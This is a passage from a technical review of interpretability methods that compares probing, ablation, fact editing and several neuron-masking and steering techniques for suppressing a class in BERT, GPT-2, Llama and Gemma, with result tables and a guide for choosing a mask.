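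The best probe layer is also uncertain, because in Pythia-160M the probe is close to its maximum from layer 6 onwards. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang handles such near-ties by taking the earliest layer within half a point of the maximum. For Pythia-160M, that rule gives a layer between 6 and 10, depending on the seed, which includes layer 7. For Mamba, it gives a layer between 20 and 23, still later than the ablation peak.

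On Parity and S3, probe accuracy and ablation damage both peak at layer 11 in Pythia-160M, and Mamba has no layer where ablating the probe's direction does clearly more damage than ablating a random one. The mismatch between the two profiles is therefore limited to Dyck, but that is still enough to show that a probe profile can't replace an ablation profile. Over Mamba's last four layers on Dyck, probe accuracy rises to 99.0 per cent while the damage from ablating the probe's direction falls from 46.3 to 0.7 per cent.

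### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) had already combined INLP with a test of the model's behaviour in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's vectors and measured how well the model could still predict words. Across six properties, including parts of speech and the start of a phrase, they found almost no correlation (about 0.09) between how well a probe could read a property and how much removing it hurt word prediction.

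Phrase starts are the clearest example of information that a probe can easily read from a layer but the model does not need there to predict words. A probe on the last layer found them with 85.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.3 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. Removing this information from that layer slightly improved word prediction, from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent.

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from each layer in turn. When they removed parts of speech from any of the first seven layers, probes on the later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, so the later layers could largely rebuild the information. When they removed them from the upper layers, the probes lost 17 to 46 points. Even with the same model and property, the layer that mattered most for word prediction depended on the input. It was layer 11 when the input included the word BERT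 had to predict, but layer 3 and its neighbours, along with layer 12, when a blank replaced that word.

A later study casts doubt on how much of the damage came from the removed properties. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the experiments and tried two gentler ways of removing a property. Mean projection takes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average vector and the average of all the others, and removes only those. LEACE is a related method with a proof that it removes all linear information about the property. The table gives drops in word-prediction accuracy from 94.1 per cent, in points, with the drop for an equal number of random directions in brackets:

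| Method | Dependency labels (41 classes) | Fine parts of speech (45) | Coarse parts of speech (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 87.1 (81.8) | 81.8 (37.7) | 32.2 (4.5) |
| INLP, repeated | 85.4 (89.5) | 79.5 (89.3) | 21.2 (3.9) |
| Mean projection | 14.6 (0.1) | 28.7 (0.3) | 7.3 (0.1) |
| LEACE | 7.3 (0.4) | 23.2 (0.1) | 3.9 (0.2) |

In the repeated experiment, removing random directions did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties. This is expected because INLP removed 779 and 765 directions for those two, and BERT's vectors have only 768 coordinates. Removing that many random directions leaves practically nothing, while INLP's directions probably overlap and leave a little more, so the comparison doesn't work as a control at that size.

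Mean projection and LEACE lowered the probe's performance almost as much as INLP and did much less damage to the model. BERT does seem to use dependency labels (which mark a word's grammatical role). But removing them with these two methods lowers its performance by only 7 to 15 points, compared with 85 for INLP, so most of the INLP drop came from damage unrelated to the labels.

The two-coordinate example shows why so few directions can be enough. Its class averages differ along (1, 1), so mean projection removes that direction and deletes both copies of the label. INLP needs many steps because removing a direction that predicts the label well does not necessarily erase the label. Jiang did not try mean projection, so the smallest number of directions that would have sufficed on Parity is unknown.

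The equivalent test for a class mask on GPT-2 would delete a single direction per target class at each layer, which means 72 runs for 12 layers and six emotions, plus random controls. When Haider and colleagues deleted one such direction at a middle layer of Llama, the model lost both the target and auxiliary classes.

### Finding a layer and changing the model there

Research on editing facts suggests that a successful intervention at one place in a model is poor evidence that the model stores something there, although claims about storage often rest on it. Researchers usually locate a fact by causal tracing. They add random noise to the vectors for "Paris" in a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model can no longer predict the answer. They then copy values from the run without noise back into a few layers and measure how much of the answer's probability returns.

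Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing shows where to edit. They edited 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, using ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one feed-forward block so that the model gives a new, false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent.

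ROME succeeds so often that its scores vary too little for tracing to explain much in this comparison. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last. The other kinds of edit that Hase and colleagues tried, including erasing a fact, are better evidence. Across all the edits and methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation in edit success on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 points. They also located the facts by setting representations to zero, which is closer to masking, and reached the same conclusion. Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers contribute. Tracing may still correctly locate the information without showing which layer is best to edit.

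Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found that editing randomly chosen attention heads often worked as well as editing heads chosen with probes. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model and made its answers more truthful by adding a fixed vector at those heads. The same method worked much less well at random heads, which suggested that the chosen heads were special. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five each worked as well as fine-tuning across all the attention layers, and none of the five had a high probe accuracy.

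Copying a value into a component and deleting its value can also lead to different conclusions about that component, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model. Suppose two components each contribute −0.5 to a score, and the model answers "no" because the total is below zero. Replacing either contribution with +1 raises the total to +0.5 and flips the answer, so either component is enough to change the decision. Deleting either one leaves the total at −0.5 and the answer at "no", so the model doesn't need either component on its own.

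A companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), compared patching and ablating the same components in a pretrained model. Their effects differed by at least 0.22 in all five cases, and by 0.85 in one, where 1 is a full recovery of the original behaviour.

### Five checks for a layer claim

Most of these problems are easy to fix. The table lists five fixes and shows how fully the GPT-2 sweep on Emotions, which singled out layer 12, applied each one.

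| Check | What to do | GPT-2 sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Random controls | Repeat the ablation with random neurons or directions, equal in number | Not done |
| Refit | Train a new probe on the ablated vectors | Not done |
| Several seeds | Repeat with separately trained models | One model |
| Rule for ties | Decide in advance which layer to name if several are close | No rule stated |
| Same vector | Take measurements from the vector that the mask changes | Probably met at layers 1 to 11, unclear at layer 12 |

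For the random controls, let N be the number of random masks and n the number that do at least as much damage as the real one. The chance of such a result if the real mask were no different from a random one is then

p = (n + 1) / (N + 1)

so 19 random masks per layer are the fewest that can give a p-value of 0.05. Ranking by mean activation favours large coordinates, so a second set of random masks should remove about as much of the vector's squared length as the real one. Without such comparisons a drop can mislead badly. In Pythia-160M on Parity, Jiang found that the probe's own direction did no more damage than a random one at 10 of the 12 layers.

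The masks for the other five emotions serve as a partial control, because they are equally large and use the same ranking rule. At layer 12, an emotion loses far more accuracy on average under its own mask than under the others, so mask size alone can't explain the target drop. Under neuron masking, the average target drop is smaller than the auxiliary drop at four of the five layers from 3 to 7, and at most 4.4 points larger at the other. The gap at layer 2 is 14.5 points, but a model that gave every text the most common label would show about the same gap.

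A refit would take 144 new probes, one for each combination of layer, class and mask type. The mask leaves 614 of GPT-2's 768 coordinates untouched, and a new probe could probably still recognise most emotions from those, even at layer 12. The mask would then have stopped the readout from using the class information without removing that information from the layer. Range masking may even make the target class easier to find, because it sets many neurons to zero mainly on target texts, and a new probe could learn that pattern.

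The number of seeds matters for the choice of layer 12. Its selectivity under neuron masking is about 22 points higher than layer 10's, the next highest. Jiang's largest single-direction drops varied by 19 to 23 points between seeds, though on a different task (Dyck) and a relative scale. Three more fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 would show whether layer 12's lead is stable.

Layer 12 is the most selective layer by a clear margin, but the layer with the largest target drop is harder to identify. The drops at layers 2 to 7 are within nine points of one another, so small differences between seeds could change which layer ranks first. In *Refit the Probe*, the best probe layer of the four-layer Mamba on Dyck was layer 2 for two seeds and layer 3 for the other two. Ablation caused a drop of 12 to 14 per cent at layer 2 and none at layer 3, so the apparent variation between models came from the choice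 of layer.

A researcher can easily fail the last check without noticing. A Mamba block returns its new contribution and the earlier stream separately, and storing only the earlier stream gives a vector that is one layer behind. Jiang found that this vector differs from the correct one by 31 per cent of its length in the middle of the network and by more than 90 per cent at either end. An earlier analysis with mismatched vectors suggested that the pretrained Mamba had no fragile layer, but the corrected analysis showed the drop of 46.3 per cent at layer 19.

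Haider and colleagues describe recording and masking the same token's vector in the residual stream, which would satisfy this check. The possible exception is layer 12, the layer they recommend, where, as noted earlier, they may have recorded the vectors after the final normalisation but masked the ones before it.

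## Comparing masks for removing one class

A mask can be useful even if a new probe could still find the class in the masked layer. Someone who wants a classifier to stop predicting one class needs a large drop on that class, small drops on the others and little damage to the model's general abilities. Haider and colleagues use these criteria to compare neuron masking with range masking in three models, and Fereidouni and colleagues use them to compare five methods in two other models, with and without a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

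### Neuron masking and range masking

In the main comparison by Haider and colleagues, both masks act at the penultimate layer. They cover 50 per cent of the neurons in BERT and GPT-2 and 30 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. The figures are drops in percentage points, averaged over the classes, and a minus sign means a rise.

| Model and dataset | Neuron masking: target accuracy | Auxiliary accuracy | Auxiliary confidence | Range masking: target accuracy | Auxiliary accuracy | Auxiliary confidence |
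|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | 27.1 | −1.2 | 7.4 | 26.1 | −1.3 | 0.9 |
| BERT, Emotions | 29.1 | −1.3 | 26.5 | 27.9 | −1.4 | 6.9 |
| BERT, DBPedia-14 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 15.5 | 16.3 | 84.9 | 6.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | 73.5 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 73.7 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 15.4 | 17.7 | 78.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 66.0 | 57.2 | 93.5 | 48.4 | 45.4 |
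| Llama, Emotions | 79.5 | 69.6 | 42.9 | 79.7 | 59.4 | 40.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 91.2 | 44.5 | 98.6 | 66.3 | 35.4 |

The two masks damage the target class almost equally in every row, so the better mask is the one that does less harm to the other (auxiliary) classes. In GPT-2 that is usually range masking, which reduces the loss of auxiliary accuracy by 6 to 14 points. BERT loses no auxiliary accuracy under either mask, but on Emotions range masking preserves about 20 points more auxiliary confidence.

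Range masking also does less harm in Llama, but neither mask removes one class selectively there. Even with range masking, the other classes lose nearly half of their accuracy on AG-News and two thirds on DBPedia-14.

The averages for Emotions and DBPedia-14 leave out the most extreme classes, which makes both masks look slightly better. With all six emotions included, the auxiliary drop in GPT-2 is 12.0 points under neuron masking and 7.6 under range masking. Most of the range-masking drop comes from the mask for class 5, which lowers accuracy on the other emotions by 28.0 points.

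GPT-2 on AG-News is the one case in which range masking costs the other classes more confidence (22.3 points against 16.3). The class-by-class results trace this to classes 2 and 3, which are business and science/technology:

| GPT-2, AG-News, 50% of neurons masked | Auxiliary accuracy, neuron masking | Auxiliary accuracy, range masking | Auxiliary confidence, neuron masking | Auxiliary confidence, range masking |
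|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 (world) | 23.1 | 1.9 | 22.4 | 0.8 |
| Class 1 (sports) | 25.3 | 5.4 | 25.7 | 6.9 |
| Class 2 (business) | 11.0 | 9.7 | 13.2 | 30.6 |
| Class 3 (science/technology) | 2.4 | 8.0 | 3.7 | 51.0 |

When science/technology is the target, range masking leaves the model correct on 87 per cent of the other texts, but with an average confidence of only 43 per cent. Most labels stay the same by a thin margin. All the scores may have shrunk together, which the single-factor check described earlier could test. Whatever the cause, neuron masking is the better choice for this class, since it also removes more of the target (94.0 points against 88.7).

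Range masking helps little when there are only two classes. On the film-review datasets IMDB and SST2, it reduces Llama's auxiliary drop by only one or two points, from just under 40. GPT-2 has no auxiliary drop to reduce. Suppressing one class slightly raises the other's accuracy, because texts that the model no longer labels "negative" are labelled "positive" instead.

### The cost to Llama's general abilities

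Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text is 7.0 before masking. Neuron masking raises it to between 11.6 and 12.8, depending on the dataset that supplied the classes, while range masking raises it only to about 8. The MMLU score, 53 per cent before masking, falls to between 50.7 and 52.6 under neuron masking and stays between 52.6 and 53.5 under range masking. The small gains under range masking are most likely noise because of the size of the test, as explained earlier.

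Some of range masking's advantage probably comes from zeroing few neurons on ordinary text. The ranges come from the token at which Llama is about to name a class, and a neuron's values at other tokens may often fall outside them, in which case the mask leaves the neuron unchanged. This helps keep the model usable, but it doesn't show that the mask does little damage when it does zero neurons. Counting the neurons zeroed per token of Wikipedia text would help distinguish a mask that rarely acts from one that does little damage when it acts.

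### Pronouns, brackets and punctuation

Llama's poor results on documents do not carry over to smaller targets. Haider and colleagues also had it predict the next token in ordinary text, where the target might be "she", a question mark or an opening bracket and the auxiliary classes were its alternatives. They masked neurons chosen by the probeless ranking, 20 per cent of them in the pronoun tests. These averages come from their results for each target:

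| Llama-3.2-3B | Neuron masking: target drop | Auxiliary drop | Rise in perplexity | Range masking: target drop | Auxiliary drop | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 73.2 | 24.2 | 2.0 | 73.3 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Final punctuation | 71.7 | 45.7 | 1.5 | 65.7 | 13.7 | 0.3 |
| Opening brackets | 69.7 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 68.3 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| Verb forms | 66.0 | 26.8 | 1.3 | 69.5 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

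Each concept had 100 test examples, so a single accuracy can easily be off by five points, but the gaps between the auxiliary columns are much larger. Range masking reaches a selectivity of 52 to 68 points here, compared with 20 to 45 for news, emotions and encyclopaedia entries in the same model.

The smaller share of neurons and the different ranking may account for some of the improvement, but they can't account for all of it, because neuron masking by mean activation was also more selective for pronouns (44 points) than for any of the document datasets. Language models predict pronouns all the time, whereas naming a category after a few solved examples is a less direct task that a mask may disrupt in more ways.

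### Other replacement values in Llama

Haider and colleagues tried three alternatives to zero on Llama: mean replacement, fixed scaling and adaptive dampening. The first two can apply to every value or only to those inside the target's range. These are plain averages over the 14 DBPedia classes, with 30 per cent of the neurons masked:

| Replacement | Where it acts | Target accuracy drop | Auxiliary accuracy drop | Selectivity, accuracy | Selectivity, confidence | Rise in perplexity |
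|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Every value | 98.1 | 90.1 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Zero | In range | 97.7 | 66.5 | 31.2 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Mean | Every value | 93.8 | 63.1 | 30.7 | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| Mean | In range | 93.6 | 41.0 | 52.6 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Fixed scaling | Every value | 70.8 | 31.8 | 39.0 | 19.0 | 3.2 |
| Fixed scaling | In range | 69.5 | 23.5 | 46.0 | 25.5 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive dampening | In range | 69.4 | 19.1 | 50.3 | 31.7 | 0.5 |

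Restricting the replacement to the range helps for every replacement value, and it affects perplexity more than the choice of value does.

Replacing values inside the range with the mean appears to be the most selective option by accuracy, but not by confidence. It cuts the average probability that Llama gives the correct label of an auxiliary text from about 56 per cent to under 7, although Llama still ranks many of these labels correctly. Replacing every value with the mean is even less selective, because it lowers confidence on the target class and on the other classes by the same amount.

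Haider and colleagues judge adaptive dampening the best of these methods, and its confidence result supports them, but it doesn't reliably remove a class. It works well for class 5, lowering target accuracy by 96.0 points and auxiliary accuracy by 14.0. For classes 6 and 7 it lowers target accuracy by only about 24 points, so the model still classifies about three quarters of the target texts correctly. Fixed scaling fails on the same two classes. A stronger setting might fix this but reduce accuracy more on the other classes. A fair comparison would tune every method to the same drop in target accuracy before comparing side effects.

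How much mean replacement raises perplexity also depends heavily on the task. With masks from AG-News, replacing every value with the mean raised perplexity by 21 to 23 points, roughly three times as much as with the other two datasets. Replacing only the values inside the range raised it by less than half a point.

### Steering with an added vector

For steering, let r be the average vector on target texts minus the average vector on texts of the other classes. Haider and colleagues add a multiple of r to Llama's residual stream at layer 14, and found −2 to be the most precise multiplier:

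h′ = h − 2r

The comparison includes three versions of steering with r. The first computes r from the average over all of a text's tokens, the second computes it from the last token alone, and the third steers only the coordinates whose values lie in the target's range. The comparison also includes the previously described narrow-range mask on all neurons, and deleting r's direction from the stream. The table gives averages over the four AG-News classes.

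| Llama-3.2-3B, AG-News | Target drop | Auxiliary drop | Selectivity | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, r from all tokens | 75.0 | 13.8 | 61.2 | 1.1 |
| Steering, r from the last token | 98.5 | 24.4 | 74.1 | 4.1 |
| The same, only in range | 97.5 | 25.9 | 71.6 | 1.3 |
| Range masking, all neurons | 93.1 | 30.1 | 63.0 | 0.6 |
| Deleting the direction | 100.0 | 97.3 | 2.7 | 995 |

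Last-token steering is more selective than any mask Haider and colleagues tried on this dataset. Its selectivity, measured by confidence, is about 52 points, compared with 24 for range masking of all neurons. It also results in a perplexity of about 11 instead of 7, but steering only in range avoids most of this increase and loses little selectivity. If Haider and colleagues chose the multiplier on the same texts they used for the results, these figures are somewhat better than they would be on new texts.

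The vector r computed from all tokens failed to remove world news, lowering accuracy on that class by only 3.3 points. Haider and colleagues took this to mean that the class has no clear steering direction. Their later experiment contradicts that, because the last-token vector lowered accuracy on the same class by 93.8 points. The class does have a direction at the token that predicts the label, and averaging over the whole text apparently blurred it.

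Deleting the direction may have failed because all texts share a large component along r, so deleting it removes much more than the difference between classes. Adding a fixed amount of r also changes that component, but preserves how it varies from text to text.

### Five methods in Gemma

Fereidouni and colleagues tested neuron masking (which they call full masking), range masking, adaptive dampening, AURA and APP on Gemma-2-2B. Besides AG-News, Emotions and DBpedia, they used four parts of speech and a seven-class task of identifying what kind of thing a name refers to.

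The first three methods apply to the top 20 or 30 per cent of neurons, depending on the dataset. AURA and APP apply to the whole layer; AURA uses a fixed factor for each neuron, while APP uses a factor that depends on the neuron's value. The table shows the published results averaged over the five datasets. Selectivity can differ slightly from the gap between the two drops because of rounding in the source. The last two columns show the same methods applied to an SAE with about 65,000 features, of which 93 are active on average.

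| Gemma-2-2B, last layer | Target drop | Auxiliary drop | Selectivity | Rise in perplexity | Selectivity in the SAE | Rise in perplexity in the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron masking | 34.9 | 23.7 | 11.0 | 18.3 | 27.6 | 3.8 |
| Range masking | 34.3 | 22.9 | 11.4 | 1.3 | 30.7 | 0.5 |
| Adaptive dampening | 24.5 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 0.7 | 31.7 | 0.3 |
| AURA | 10.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 2.0 | 43.9 | 0.4 |
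| APP | 18.3 | 2.0 | 16.3 | 0.3 | 40.8 | 0.2 |

In the base model, range masking is about as selective as neuron masking, reaching 16.8 points on DBpedia compared with 16.9. But it raises perplexity on ordinary text by only 0.7, while neuron masking raises it by 10.9.

APP is the most selective method on average and the least disruptive on all five datasets, but it usually removes little of the target class. On DBpedia, target accuracy falls by 12.6 points under APP and 36.4 under neuron masking. On the naming task, it falls by 9.2 and 25.9 points. AG-News is the only dataset where APP removes more of the target than neuron masking (35.6 points against 28.4) while lowering accuracy on the other classes by less than one point. On the other datasets, APP does little harm to the other classes partly because it is a weak intervention, so its lead might shrink if the other methods were weakened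 to match.

### Masking inside a sparse autoencoder

Masking inside an SAE means converting the layer's vector into features, changing the features linked to the target class, and converting the result back into a vector. Fereidouni and colleagues tried four SAEs on Gemma and excluded any feature that was active on less than 10 per cent of a class's inputs.

Each method has 40 comparisons between an SAE and the base model, covering four SAEs, five datasets and two measures of selectivity, one based on accuracy and the other on confidence. AURA was more selective in the SAE than in the base model in all 40 comparisons and APP in 38, but neuron masking (here, zeroing whole features) in only 19. AURA most often had the highest selectivity by accuracy, and APP by confidence. On every dataset, APP was more selective by confidence in SAEs with 65,000 features than in those with 16,000.

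On AG-News, in the SAE from the table, zeroing whole features had the highest selectivity for accuracy of the five methods (60.2 points). Its selectivity for confidence was 0.6 points, because confidence fell by 43.4 points on the target class and 42.8 on the other classes. On parts of speech, accuracy fell by 67.6 points on both the target and the other classes, so the method had no selectivity.

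Masking in an SAE can harm the language model more than masking in the base model. Fereidouni and colleagues repeated the experiment with the distilled DeepSeek-R1 and one SAE. APP's average selectivity for accuracy rose from 14.3 points in the base model to 42.1 in the SAE, much as in Gemma, but the average increase in perplexity also grew, from 0.1 to 3.5. On parts of speech, APP raised perplexity by 7.1 and AURA by only 2.5. The SAE also reconstructs the original vector imperfectly. The very small rises in perplexity in Gemma suggest that the baseline already includes this loss. If so, anyone adding an SAE to a working classifier has to count it separately.

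### Does class separation predict selectivity?

To measure how well single neurons separate the classes, Fereidouni and colleagues compare each neuron's distributions for the n classes. With f(k) as the distribution for class k and M as the average of all n distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = H(M) − [H(f(1)) + … + H(f(n))] / n

where H is the entropy of a distribution in bits, a measure of how spread out it is. If all classes have the same distribution, averaging them changes nothing and the divergence is zero. If they don't overlap at all, it reaches its maximum, log₂ n. The neuron's separability score is

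D = √(JSD / log₂ n)

which runs from 0 to 1, and a layer's score is the average over its neurons.

The invented neuron used earlier has class means of 2.0 and 3.5, which are 3.75 standard deviations apart, and it scores 0.94. If the second mean were 2.4, one standard deviation from the first, it would score 0.40. A distance of 2.5 standard deviations corresponds to a score of 0.80, and beyond that distance range masking spares more than half of the second class.

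Gemma's last layer scores between 0.31 and 0.41 on the five datasets, so its typical neuron separates the classes poorly. This would explain why range masking and neuron masking are about equally selective there. The SAE from the table scores between 0.45 and 0.71. Some of that increase comes from the measure itself, because a feature active for only one class automatically scores 1.

Across both models and all the SAEs, the separability score correlates with selectivity for accuracy at 0.77 for the average of the four partial methods and 0.66 for neuron masking. Separability therefore accounts for about 59 and 43 per cent of the variation, respectively. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that partial methods make better use of separated classes than neuron masking does.

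The data consist of 35 points, one for each combination of dataset and base model or SAE. SAEs have both higher scores and higher selectivity than base models, which could produce a correlation even if separability made no difference within either group. Recalculated from the published figures, the correlation for the partial methods is 0.66 on the ten base-model points and 0.56 on the 25 SAE points, so it is weaker within each group but still present.

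One clear exception is DeepSeek's SAE on Emotions, which has a high score (0.64) but a low average selectivity (9.1 points). All five methods lowered target accuracy there by 9.8 points. The model probably had little accuracy to lose on that dataset, so target accuracy couldn't drop much however well the neurons separate the class.

### Where the two papers differ, and what others have found

Both papers find that partial methods harm performance on ordinary text far less than neuron masking does. Both also find that masks on the original neurons isolate a class poorly in language models that have not been fine-tuned, at least for document classes.

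The studies differ in how much accuracy range masking preserves on the other classes compared with neuron masking. In Llama, it preserves between 10 and 25 points more. In Gemma, it preserves at most 5 points more, and on AG-News and Emotions it does slightly more harm than neuron masking. Haider and colleagues favour adaptive dampening, but in Gemma it is less selective than range masking on average. The experiments differ in model, prompts and the share of neurons masked, and perhaps in depth. Fereidouni and colleagues intervene immediately before the readout, whereas intervening at "the penultimate layer" in Llama may leave one more layer to process the masked vector.

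Agreement between the papers is also weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be, because Haider, Ju and Siddique co-authored both. Both papers report the same data for SAE masking on DBpedia, down to the perplexity figures, so those results count once. Fereidouni and colleagues report one run per experiment. They repeated some experiments, including AG-News, and got identical outcomes, which shows that the code is deterministic but not how results would vary with other training data or another SAE.

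No independent group appears to have replicated either comparison. The closest outside work, *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026), compares a different set of three masks on neurons linked to emotions and figures of speech. Zeroing the neurons raised accuracy, replacing them with their mean barely lowered it on most tasks, and an "adaptive" mask, which is different from adaptive dampening, lowered it consistently. The researchers tuned the adaptive mask's strength and choice of neurons on a separate set of texts, so the tuning may explain its success as much as the type of mask does.

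The choice between zero and the mean seems to matter more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports both ablations for the 1 per cent of units most involved in grammar, in seven language models. The resulting drops correlated at 0.988 or higher in five models, including Llama and Mistral, whose mean activations were almost zero. The correlation was 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2, where the means were often well away from zero. Haider and colleagues tested alternatives to zero only in Llama, so their GPT-2 results could change with another replacement value.

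Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, examined which classes predictions move to when one class is suppressed. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct assign 60 questionnaire statements to five personality traits, and intervened on the 30 per cent of feed-forward hidden units most selective for a trait. When they set the true trait's units to very low values at layer 16, a probe's predictions scattered over the other traits. When they also raised another trait's units, most predictions moved to that trait, with success rates above 80 per cent for some traits.

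The model's own answers were harder to control. The best results, at around 50 per cent, required changing units throughout the model, and changing layer 16 alone almost never produced the intended label. Haider and colleagues found large drops after masking a single layer, which is compatible with this result because they masked coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units. Harada and Hamada also counted only switches to a chosen label, while a mask that removes a class can succeed whatever the model answers instead.

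### Choosing a mask

For a fine-tuned classifier like GPT-2, range masking is a sensible default, with neuron masking as a check for each class. For a language model that classifies from a prompt, steering at the last token has the best results so far, though only on one dataset. If a suitable SAE exists for the layer, AURA and APP are more selective when applied to its features than any method applied to Gemma's own neurons. APP suits cases where fluency matters more than complete removal.

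The table gives selectivity in points of accuracy and loss of fluency as the rise in perplexity. Ranges cover the datasets tested. The Llama and GPT-2 figures come from Haider and colleagues, and the Gemma figures from Fereidouni and colleagues.

| Method | Data needed | Selectivity | Fluency cost | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron masking | Target texts | GPT-2: 63 to 72; Llama: 8 to 27; Gemma: 4 to 17 | Llama: 4.6 to 5.8; Gemma: 11 to 24 | As a baseline, or when fluency is irrelevant |
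| Range masking | Target texts | GPT-2: 69 to 79; Llama: 20 to 45; Gemma: 4 to 17 | Llama: 0.9 to 1.1; Gemma: 0.7 to 2.3 | Fine-tuned classifiers with several classes; words and punctuation |
| Mean replacement in range | Target texts and general text | Llama, DBPedia-14: 53, but 5 by confidence | 0.5 | Only if confidence is irrelevant |
| Fixed scaling in range | Target texts | Llama, DBPedia-14: 46 | 0.7 | When partial removal is enough |
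| Adaptive dampening | Target texts | Llama, DBPedia-14: 50; Gemma: 3 to 16 | Llama: 0.5; Gemma: 0.4 to 1.2 | To protect other classes, after checking that the target really goes |
| Last-token steering in range | Target and other texts | Llama, AG-News: 72 | 1.3 | Models that classify from a prompt |
| AURA | Target and other texts | Gemma: −2 to 11; in the SAE: 34 to 58 | Gemma: 1.2 to 2.8; in the SAE: 0.3 to 0.6 | With an SAE, for stronger removal |
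| APP | Labelled texts for every class | Gemma: 5 to 35; in the SAE: 23 to 60 | Gemma: 0.1 to 0.6; in the SAE: 0.1 to 0.3 | When fluency comes first, with or without an SAE |
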